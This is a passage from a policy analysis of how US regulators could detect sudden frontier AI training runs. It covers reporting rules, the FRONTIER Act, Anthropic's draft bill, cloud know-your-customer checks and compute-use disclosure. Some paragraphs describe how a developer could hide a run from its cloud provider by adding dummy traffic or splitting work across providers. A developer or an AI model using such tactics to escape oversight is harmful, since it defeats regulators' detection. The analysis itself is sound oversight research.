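A sudden run could have started and passed the reporting threshold between two quarterly reports. Suppose a company truthfully reported on 15 April that it planned no such run, then changed its mind and started one on 22 April. On 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, the run would have passed the threshold of 10^26 FLOP on 21 May. The company would have had to report it on 15 July, 55 days later, because notices were to cover the past quarter as well as future plans. Even if the bureau had sent its questions that day, the answers would not have been due until 14 August. A run starting the same day on a million H100-equivalents would have passed the threshold by 4 May,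 even at 10% utilisation.

Companies did not have to update a notice between the quarterly dates, so a laboratory could have reported a planned run, made it fifty times larger the next day and not reported the change until July. The first notice might also have revealed little, because a leading laboratory nearly always has a large run planned for the next six months. Officials would have learned more from the follow-up answers if they asked for start dates, the number of chips and expected compute.

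The bureau invited comments on whether quarterly reporting was frequent enough. Also requiring a short notice whenever a company decided on an unreported run would have closed most of the gap with little added burden.

### Objections to the scheme

Critics of the order, many of them Republicans and conservative legal groups, argued that Congress had not written the Defense Production Act for this purpose. Presidents had mainly used it to secure supplies in wars and emergencies, whereas the order seemed to set up continuing supervision of a civilian technology. The bureau answered in the Federal Register notice that the Act expressly authorises studies of American industrial capacity. The Act also defines national defence broadly enough to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

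The bureau's argument is more convincing for the reports on large clusters and planned runs, which closely resemble an ordinary survey of industrial capacity. Test results on whether a model helps terrorists look more like safety regulation, even though the military would want them. A court could have struck down the safety questions and left the cluster reports in place, preserving most of the scheme's value for detecting a sudden run. No court decided the matter before Trump revoked the order.

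The objection that reporting would burden companies was weaker. The bureau estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that all respondents together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee. The number of companies would have grown as computing got cheaper, but the bureau planned to update the thresholds.

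Companies also had reason to worry about confidentiality, because the bureau would have held the training plans and security arrangements of every leading laboratory in one place. The bureau acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it. The Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence.

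### The revocation

Comments on the draft closed on 11 October 2024, and the bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day. The White House said the order had placed unnecessarily burdensome requirements on AI companies that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. Three days later, Trump issued a second order requiring officials to review all actions their agencies had taken under the revoked order and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. The bureau appears not to have issued a final reporting rule since.

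The quarterly reports therefore never began. The government did receive answers to the January 2024 survey, but it has not published them or named the companies that replied. The answers may have included few runs above the threshold, since hardly any model had reached it by then.

Trump revoked the order, but a later president could still ask for the same reports under the Defense Production Act, as long as Congress keeps renewing the relevant powers, which expire periodically. A permanent rule would take months and would probably face a challenge in court.

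### Voluntary review before release

The current administration has since taken more interest in frontier models, but mostly at release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access to their models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, reviews the models. The National Security Agency has also used an Anthropic model to search for security flaws in Microsoft products.

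By late July the White House was close to completing a voluntary framework for such reviews. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions, including how the review would work, which models would count as frontier, and whether the framework would really be voluntary.

The doubt about voluntariness came from an order the Commerce Department issued under export-control law on 12 June. It required Anthropic to suspend access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. The order effectively forced the models offline, and a bipartisan group of House members asked the administration in a letter why it had acted and whether other companies should expect the same, Duncan (2026)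 reported in the Washington Post. LawAI, a legal research institute, described the result as a de facto licensing regime and called for a proper statute.

The episode shows that federal officials can stop the use of a model within days once they know about it, but not whether they can find a model that a company has not announced. A pre-release review begins when the developer presents a model, after training has ended and perhaps after months of internal use. A model that the developer never plans to release does not get this review.

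The policy researcher Helen Toner raised this problem in June, in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Toner pointed out that company insiders could misuse an unreleased model, or that it could leak to adversaries. Toner suggested assessing each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Such assessments would find models in internal use that a release review misses. A quarterly schedule would still leave room for a sudden run between assessments, as the 2024 draft did.

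The Washington Examiner reported that in October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It involves the intelligence agencies more closely in AI policy, but a task force cannot compel a company to report its training runs unless a statute authorizes it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with four colleagues in July 2026. It is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

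The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would adopt the state laws' 10^26 threshold, New York's requirements for registration, quarterly risk summaries and 72-hour incident reports, and Illinois's requirement for annual audits. Companies would file with the Commerce Department. The fine for developing a frontier model without registering would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. But to register, companies would have to give only their names, addresses, owners and contacts, not details of their chips or planned training runs.

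A developer counts as large only if it has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. This definition, like California's, excludes a new laboratory with no sales.

The bill would also let officials raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. That made sense when legislators expected ever larger runs, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models have since fallen below 10^26 FLOP. If other developers' models do too, the department would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

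A duty on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, is more promising for detection. They would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to assess their risks continuously, including risks from internal use. The verifier would have access to records, staff and computer systems, and would be very unlikely to miss a decision to move most of a company's chips to one run. It would send its reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften them first.

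The verifier would decide how often to report, but would have to report at least every six months. The bill also provides for supplemental reports on the management of catastrophic risk, but starting a training run is not in itself a failure to manage risk. Officials could therefore learn of a run months after the verifier did. The system would also take time to set up. If the bill became law in January 2027, the department would have until July to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier.

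The bill would give officials strong powers once they knew of a danger. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, notes that the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even inside the company that developed it.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft uses the 10^25 threshold discussed earlier. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it represented proposals the company had advocated since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

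The draft relies on independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each laboratory and its frontier models. The laboratory could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to report them to the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

The 72 hours start when the assessment ends, so the report could come much later than 72 hours after training. If a company finished training on 1 March and the evaluator spent three weeks testing the model, the report would be due on 25 March. The company's staff could have been using the model for more than three weeks by then. An evaluator who noticed that a large run had started, but saw no imminent risk, would not have to report anything under this provision.

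The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the thresholds in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and that no other agency could suspend a model. Evidence about an unfinished model would rarely meet this standard.

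Safety advocates criticized the draft as weaker than the FRONTIER Act. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) objects that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model in use, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

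Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the need for a court. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and the law should guard against its abuse, although "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz (2026) acknowledges in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that a court could issue a temporary order without first notifying the developer. But Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to suspend a model immediately and argue about it afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible.

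Both sides have a reasonable concern. The June order against Anthropic came without an official explanation, and a court can restrain that kind of arbitrary action. But in a sudden run, each added step uses up warning time, which may be only a few days. Mowshowitz also points out that the laboratory's chosen evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. If so, weak standards for evaluators would affect detection as well as blocking.

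The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If it overrode the requirements for the states' confidential summaries and the Illinois audits, officials would lose those sources unless the federal law replaced them. State whistleblower laws would remain in force, so employees could still report under them.

Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Cimino offered to discuss blocking and the risk thresholds further but proposed no specific change. The dispute over blocking has also affected the Senate, where three senators were close to proposing a bipartisan bill. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, relaying a report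 by Punchbowl, says that disagreements with Anthropic put the bill on hold. The company objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions and wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks.

In late November, Anthropic's chief executive went further than the draft, setting out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). One calls for evaluators inside the laboratories with access like an employee's, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. As with the testers proposed in California, the evaluators' value for detecting a sudden run would depend on a duty to report it at once.

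Amodei also proposes a waiting period before a company may use a new frontier model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts the proposed legal minimum at 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted voluntarily. A compulsory wait would give officials two or three months to act before that use began, even if they learned of the training run only when it ended, but it would not delay other uses of the model. Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, so outsiders know roughly when that run should start. No American law requires developers to disclose this.

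## Customer checks by cloud providers

When OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model, the chips nearly always belong to another company, usually a cloud provider, which rents out computing capacity over the internet. In the type of rental called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer runs its own software on the provider's machines. The provider assigns the chips, bills for them and supplies their power, so it could notice a large run within days or even hours.

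Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud providers could help detect large training runs. Banks have long had to verify who their customers are and report suspicious payments. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed similar duties for cloud providers, which would also have to report large training runs by foreign customers. The department has never put the proposal into force.

### What a provider can observe

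A provider normally doesn't read its customers' data or code, but its contracts and bills show how many chips each customer has, where they are and how long the customer has them. The provider can use these records to calculate the most training compute a customer could have used. An H100 performs about 7 × 10^18 operations an hour at its peak 8-bit speed, so reaching 10^26 FLOP takes at least about 14 million H100-hours. Almost all customers use less than that, so the provider can rule them out without any monitoring.

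A customer with 100,000 H100s uses 14 million chip-hours in six days, whatever the chips are doing. The bill is particularly unhelpful for detecting a sudden run, because large customers often reserve capacity for months or years. If a laboratory stops its experiments and uses all its reserved chips for one training job, the bill may not change.

Network traffic and power use can also help a provider tell pretraining from inference. In pretraining, the chips exchange corrections after each batch, so traffic between the machines tends to come in regular bursts, and power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. In inference, small groups of chips answer separate requests, and the load varies with users' daily activity.

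| Record | Pretraining | Inference for customers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in regular bursts across the cluster | Mostly within small groups | Mostly within small groups, with periodic updates to all |
| Traffic to and from outside | Little | Continuous, and heavier when users are awake | Often little |
| Power use | High, with sudden dips across the cluster | Varies with demand | Between the two |

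Reinforcement learning is the hardest kind of training to recognise because much of it consists of running the model. A cloud provider can distinguish it from a public chatbot by its lack of outside traffic, but not from internal use, such as hundreds of AI agents writing code for the developer's own staff.

How much a provider sees also depends on the service it sells. If the provider's own software schedules the jobs, the provider knows when each job starts and how many chips it uses. If the provider rents out bare machines, the customer controls the operating system, and the provider may have only the readings from its network switches and power meters.

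### Can these records tell training from inference?

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (March 2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers should protect AI systems from theft and attack, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing, and act against customers who break the rules. They say a provider can determine a workload's type and the compute it has used from non-confidential information, most of which the provider already has. A government could then check a developer's report against the provider's records.

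Most experiments that bear on this claim had other purposes. In *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud*, Patel, Choukse and colleagues measured the power use of production clusters to find out whether a data centre could fit in more servers. Training clusters peaked at 97% of the power set aside for them, and inference clusters at 79%. Within two seconds, power use could swing by 37.5% of capacity in the training clusters, compared with 9% in the inference clusters. These differences are large, but the study did not test how often an observer would confuse training with inference. Operators also have good reason to smooth out the swings, because they strain electrical equipment, and a smoothed training run would look more like inference.

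Two other experiments do give error rates. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Copos and Peisert tried to identify standard scientific programs from the power use of a single rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They reached a precision (the share of identifications that were right) and recall (the share of relevant cases found) of up to 95%. Weiss and colleagues used logs from a shared academic cluster, the MIT SuperCloud, to sort jobs by the kind of neural network involved. Their best models were right more than 95% of the time, but the logs included readings from inside the machines, which a provider of bare machines may not have.

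A regulator would need to know whether one of a provider's largest customers is training a frontier model, perhaps while trying to hide it. Neither experiment tested this. The users in these tests weren't hiding anything, but a customer who wanted to hide training could add dummy traffic or stagger the work, though this would slow the work somewhat.

Software that is 95% accurate can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a provider handles 2,000 substantial jobs in a month, ten of which are large training runs, and its software misclassifies 5% of each kind. It would detect nine or ten of the runs and raise about 100 false alarms. If the provider first used billing records to exclude customers with too few chip-hours, and 30 jobs remained, including all ten runs, the same software would raise about one false alarm. The provider could then ask the customer about the job. The error rates therefore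 matter less for very large runs than they first appear, provided that the customer is honest or the provider looks closely.

### From hackers to training runs

The Commerce Department's proposal began as a measure against hackers. *Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021), issued on the last full day of the first Trump administration, called for further steps against foreign cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also drafted the quarterly reporting rule of September 2024, explains in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that foreign attackers were renting American servers and quickly moving to new ones after an attack. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were.

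The 2021 order required the department to write rules making American providers verify their foreign customers. The department asked for comments that September and received 21. In October 2023, Biden's Executive Order 14110 added the duty to report large training runs by foreign customers and required providers to make their foreign resellers check identities. BIS combined all these requirements in one proposed rule, published on 29 January 2024.

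The proposed rule in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) would have required a provider to find out, before opening an account, whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25% of it. If they were all US persons, the provider would have had no further duties for that account. The law firm Akin Gump points out in *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* that providers would still have had to identify the beneficial owners behind every account.

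The provider would collect a foreign customer's or owner's name, address, email address, telephone number and source of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account. It would check these against documents or other evidence until it could reasonably believe it knew who the customer was, and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed. A provider that couldn't verify a customer's identity would need a procedure for refusing, restricting or closing the account.

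Foreign resellers, which buy capacity from American providers and sell it on, would have to run the same checks. Otherwise, a customer could avoid scrutiny by renting the same machines through a reseller abroad. The American provider would be responsible for its resellers' compliance, and would have to stop supplying a reseller within 30 days if it knew the reseller had not fixed its failings.

Each provider would also have had to certify its programme to the department every year, describing the tools it used to detect a training run that might produce a model of concern. The proposal did not specify the tools, but a provider with none would have had to disclose that.

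### The duty to report a training run

The reporting duty covered any transaction by or for a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for cyberattacks. Proposed transactions also counted, so a provider might have had to report when the customer signed the contract, before training began.

The proposal would have required a provider to report such a transaction when it had "knowledge" of it. The definition came from export-control law, where knowledge includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. Officials can infer that awareness if a company consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids learning them. A provider that saw a foreign start-up run 100,000 chips in sync for a week, and decided not to ask why, would have struggled to argue that it did not know.

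In one example from BIS, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in computing credits. The investor must report if it has reason to believe that the foreign company will use the credits to train a model of concern. In another, an American company agrees to train a modest model for a foreign client, but changes to the training, or new insights into what the model can do, give it reason to believe the model will meet the technical conditions. The duty to report then begins partway through the run. This situation is the closest to a sudden run on chips that the customer already rents.

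A weakness of the standard was that it penalised providers for ignoring what they had seen but did not clearly require them to look. A provider took on legal risk by analysing its network traffic, because without that analysis it might honestly have known nothing.

The proposal also set no numerical threshold, leaving BIS to define the technical conditions for a "large" model later in interpretive rules. Until then, a model counted only if it met both of the 2023 order's interim limits, one for the training run and one for the cluster. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended in its *Comment on BIS Request for Comment* that BIS set a compute threshold and adjust it over time. Providers would have needed a threshold because they can estimate compute from their own records but can hardly judge whether an unfinished model will be good at hacking.

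| Document | Sent by | Sent to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report on a direct customer | US provider | Commerce Department | 15 days after the transaction or after learning of it |
| First report on a reseller's customer | Foreign reseller | US provider | 15 days after the transaction or after learning of it |
| The reseller's report, passed on | US provider | Commerce Department | 30 days after the transaction |
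| Answers to further questions | US provider | Commerce Department | 15 days after the request |
| Correction of an error | US provider | Commerce Department | 15 days after learning of the error |

Suppose a foreign company had signed a contract on 1 March and begun training the same day on 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation. The run would have reached the threshold of 10^26 FLOP on 30 March. The provider's report would have been due by 16 March, giving officials two weeks' warning. If the customer had rented through a reseller, the report could have arrived on 31 March, a day after the run reached the threshold. On a million H100-equivalents, the run would have passed the threshold in 12 days even at 10% utilisation, before any report was due.

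The provider would have had to report the customer's name and owners, the estimated number of operations, the type of chip, and the expected start and end dates of the run. From those dates, which the European guidelines do not call for, an official could have calculated the warning time immediately.

The maximum civil fine for a violation was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, at the earlier estimate of $140 million in chip rental, the maximum would be $280 million. Wilful violations could bring up to 20 years in prison.

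The proposal contained no quick way to stop a training run. The Commerce Secretary could restrict the accounts of foreign persons who used American cloud services for cyberattacks, but providers would have had 180 days after the decision to apply the restriction.

### Where the proposal stands

The comment period ended on 29 April 2024. AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

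One of the two orders behind it, Executive Order 14110, has been revoked, which removed the instruction to require checks by foreign resellers and reports on training runs. The other, Executive Order 13984, appears to remain in force. A presidential notice in the Federal Register (2026), which extended the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in March, lists both orders among the measures taken under that emergency but describes only Executive Order 14110 as revoked.

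The department could still finalize the identity-check rules under the 2021 order. It would probably need a new order or an act of Congress to bring back the training reports. For now, an American provider that notices a foreign customer's large run has no general duty to tell anyone.

### Export rules that reach rented chips

Since 2025 the government has dealt with rented computing mainly through export controls, which restrict what foreigners may obtain but do not require reports on what they train.

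In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a warning for cloud providers to the government's list of "red flags", or signs that a company should make inquiries before going ahead with a deal. The new red flag, reproduced in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), applied when a provider helped train a model for a company based outside the United States and a group of close allies, if the model's parameters were subject to export controls. At the time, those controls covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to take the finished model abroad and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

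This rule would have required providers to ask the right customers the right question, but the government would have learned the answer only through a licence application. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and AGORA now lists it as defunct.

On the same day, the department issued a policy statement on training models for Chinese parties. It warned that existing law might require a licence when a company knew that a model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The warning also covered companies that sold advanced chips to a foreign cloud provider knowing it would train such a model for a party based in one of those countries, and Americans who supported the training. The department does not seem to have withdrawn the statement, but it created no reporting duty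 and helps only when someone already knows what the model is for.

A November 2026 rule goes further. BIS (2026) says it is meant to stop companies from getting round chip restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they are for a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement depends on where the customer or its parent is based, so officials need not show a military purpose.

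The law firm says the rule took effect on 19 November. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported a 90-day delay, but it appeared three days before the official publication, so the law firm's date is more likely to be right.

*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that sales to third-party data centres abroad will come under much closer scrutiny. To comply, a data centre has to know who its large customers are and who owns them, which is the core of a KYC check. Its licence application would also show officials who some of the foreign renters of compute are. But a licence concerns access to the chips, and the rule's main provisions don't require anyone to report that a customer with access has begun a large training run.

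### Bills in Congress

The November rule controls the chips themselves and is aimed at data centres abroad. A Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States exports nothing. The Remote Access Security Act is meant to fill this gap. The Office of Senator McCormick (2025), who is a sponsor of the Senate version, argued that bad actors could train models on American chips remotely and that BIS had no authority to require a licence for this.

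The version of the *Remote Access Security Act* that the U.S. House passed would let the Commerce Department control remote access as it controls exports. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from another location, if the Commerce Secretary decides that the use could seriously endanger national security or foreign policy. This covers both careless and deliberate access. The bill does not itself require providers to verify customers or report training runs, but the department could attach such conditions when it wrote the rules.

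The House passed the Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 2683) by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). The Senate has been slower. ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026) urged senators in February to make the bill a priority. Advocates were still campaigning for it in June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it.

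Other chip bills then took a faster route through the annual defence bill, but the Remote Access Security Act is not among the three that the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) named in July. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported in September that the defence bill was itself stuck until after the November elections. The Remote Access Security Act does not appear to have become law.

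A second House bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), an article by the news agency IANS. The bill might reassure providers that worry about breaking confidentiality promises. But a provider that reports a suspicious run may lose a customer worth tens of millions of dollars, so a voluntary system would probably miss some of the most important cases.

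### The industry's objections

Providers and their allies opposed the 2024 proposal on several grounds. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, said that key terms lacked coherent definitions and that the department had no substantial evidence the rule would work. The proposed definition of infrastructure as a service was broad enough to include free trials and small virtual servers, so a company that rented out machines for a few dollars a month would have had to check the owners behind each account.

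That breadth made some sense against hackers, who need only a small server, but it makes no sense for detecting training runs. A duty limited to customers who use more than, say, a million chip-hours a month would affect very few accounts and still include every customer able to reach 10^26 FLOP within a year. A government could therefore answer much of the objection by separating the two purposes that the proposal combined.

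In its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), the technology policy think tank ITIF warned that the checks would draw security staff away from finding actual attacks. ITIF also doubted that they would stop a group such as Volt Typhoon, Chinese state hackers who used valid accounts and stayed hidden for a long time. This argument is persuasive about hacking but much less so about training, because an intruder could hardly use 100,000 chips through someone else's account for a month without the owner noticing.

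Front companies are a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) predicted that hostile customers would recruit Americans to sign up for them or invent American identities, and that providers would have a false sense of security. A well-funded state could set up an American company with American owners on paper. For a large run, the company would also have to explain where its money came from, but the proposal would have exempted it from further checks once the provider accepted that its owners were American.

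IST preferred an alternative within the proposal that would have exempted providers from the identity checks if they ran an approved programme to detect and deter abuse. They would still have had to report training runs, so the exemption would have weakened detection only slightly. The department would have looked favourably on providers that joined a consortium to share warning signs, and a consortium might have noticed a customer dividing its work among several members.

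In 2021, before the plan included training reports, most commenters already expected substantial compliance costs. Some feared that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States, and others asked the department to respect European and Californian privacy law. BIS acknowledged that some providers would face costs, but said that the checks would vary with a provider's size and risks, that exemptions would be available, and that the data it wanted was either not protected by privacy law or fell under an exception.

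The bureau had no complete answer to concerns about lost business, because it cannot regulate a foreign company with no American connection. CSET therefore recommended coordinating identity checks and training reports with allies. In the meantime, American companies have been in a strong position, because the five largest owners of AI chips are all American and few foreign providers could offer 100,000 AI chips at short notice.

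### Runs that customer checks would miss

The largest gap in the 2024 proposal was that it excluded American customers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their chips, accounted for almost half of the computing capacity used by the five laboratories in the first section's table. Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google would not have had to report a training run by either company, however large. The export rules and the bills in Congress also leave out domestic customers.

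The proposal excludes American customers because the law behind it deals with foreign threats. A duty based on the size of the run, regardless of the customer's nationality, would cover the rented computing clusters that matter most. But it would need a different legal basis, and American companies would object that the government was watching their research.

A customer can also spread its work over several providers, which suits reinforcement learning better than pretraining. Suppose a developer rents 25,000 H100-equivalents from each of four companies and uses them all for one model. After 29 days at 40% utilisation, the total reaches 10^26 FLOP, but each provider has seen only a quarter of that. If providers had to report at 10^25 FLOP instead, all four reports would be due after about 12 days, and an official who compared them could add up the total.

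Even a perfect identity check gives a cloud provider little information about what a customer is using the chips for. Knowing that the customer is OpenAI doesn't tell the provider whether this week's work is a series of experiments or a single large training run. For an established laboratory, identity checks therefore add almost nothing to detection, which depends on the records of chips, traffic and power.

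Closer monitoring of those records would make the privacy problem worse. Detailed traffic and power readings could reveal how a laboratory trains its models, and some providers compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic while training rival models. Anthropic would have good reason to resist a rule that made Google study its workloads, and customers might encrypt or disguise more of their traffic in response. Under a narrower duty, the provider would send only the customer's total chip-hours and the number of chips in its largest single job directly to an authority. The provider could often get the chip-hours from its bills, and could supply the job size wherever its own software schedules the work.

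Some providers also have a financial reason not to report a customer. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a report that led officials to delay a run could reduce both the provider's cloud revenue and the value of its investment. A legal duty to report, with large penalties, would counter that incentive better than a voluntary scheme, but it would not cover a run that Google or Meta carried out on its own chips.

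## Clusters that a developer owns itself

Google trains its models on its own chips and in its own data centres. It doesn't rent them from a cloud provider, so nobody outside the company checks the customer, sends a bill or could report an unusual job. A cloud provider can often tell training from inference by the traffic between machines, but here only the company training the model could study that traffic. Google can also decide internally to move chips from serving customers to training, without a new contract.

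At the end of 2025, Google used about 3.4 million H100-equivalents for work outside its laboratory, Google DeepMind, such as ranking advertisements and serving cloud customers. If Google had moved 500,000 of them to one training run, and the links between them were fast enough, the run would have passed 10^26 FLOP in less than six days at 40% utilisation.

Google is the largest owner of this kind, but there are many others.

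| Kind of holder | Examples | Outsiders who might notice a run |
|---|---|---|
| Technology group with its own laboratory | Google, Meta | Users of its other products, if they get slower |
| Developer that builds its own clusters | SpaceXAI | Companies that rent its spare capacity |
| Large cloud company that also trains models | Microsoft, Amazon | Cloud customers who cannot get chips |
| Smaller cloud company | Nebius, Nscale, Lambda | Its customers |
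| State-backed project | National "sovereign AI" programmes | The government that supports it |
| Scientific institution | US national laboratories | Scientists whose jobs have to wait |
| Company that buys chips for its own models | Firms that want to keep their data private | Hardly anyone |

Epoch AI estimates that state-backed projects made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025. Companies seem to own most of these projects, so a government that helped pay for the chips may not know what is being run on them. The state does own the cluster at a national laboratory, but the officials who know about a run there may work for a different department from those who oversee AI.

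When a developer owns its cluster, there is no cloud provider to check the customer, and current law does little to fill that gap. California's quarterly summaries cover risk from internal use and need not mention chips. The federal reporting trigger for clusters would have produced a list of private American owners, but it never came into regular use. Companies and researchers have proposed publishing how a company divides its computing power, placing outside evaluators in its offices, and having its machines keep records that an inspector can check.

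### Publishing how a company uses its chips

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, gives figures for how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. Anthropic rents its chips, but a company that owns them could publish the same figures. Anthropic says it included compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

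Anthropic's compute figures cover a single week, 13 to 20 July. Safety work used about 6% of the compute for AI research and development, and AI-driven research used about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the safety share does not measure its overall safety effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model.

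These percentages would be a poor way to detect a sudden run. They are shares of research computing and leave out the chips that serve customers. If the company moved enough chips from serving customers to one training run to increase its research computing by 50%, the safety share would fall from 6% to 4%. An outsider seeing that drop could not tell whether a large run had begun or the company had cancelled some safety projects. The figures also appeared two months after the week they describe.

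Anthropic took about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and had Claude judge how far AI had taken over each kind of task. By August, Claude was leading about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. If AI agents take over more of the work of preparing and supervising training runs, fewer people will need to know about each run, and employees will become a less dependable source of information about them.

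Dean and Larsen's proposed database of jobs would be much more detailed. The entry for a research job would list its owner, chip type, time window, code and data, as well as any AI agent that started it and any further jobs it started. The entry for a job that serves a customer would list the customer's key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the company will train on the exchange.

The company then converts chip hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours, so that an hour on a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. AI software and staff sort the jobs by whether they help build more capable models. Work that advances both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work, because otherwise a company could relabel much of its research as safety work. The company also estimates how many chips stood idle, for instance because they were spares or had just arrived.

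Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with two invented companies, one developing AI at full speed and the other deliberately slowing down.

| Use of compute | At full speed | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and training | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the exchanges later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving other customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
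| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the company's capabilities share. The company would publish such figures about every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not advancing capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be selected.

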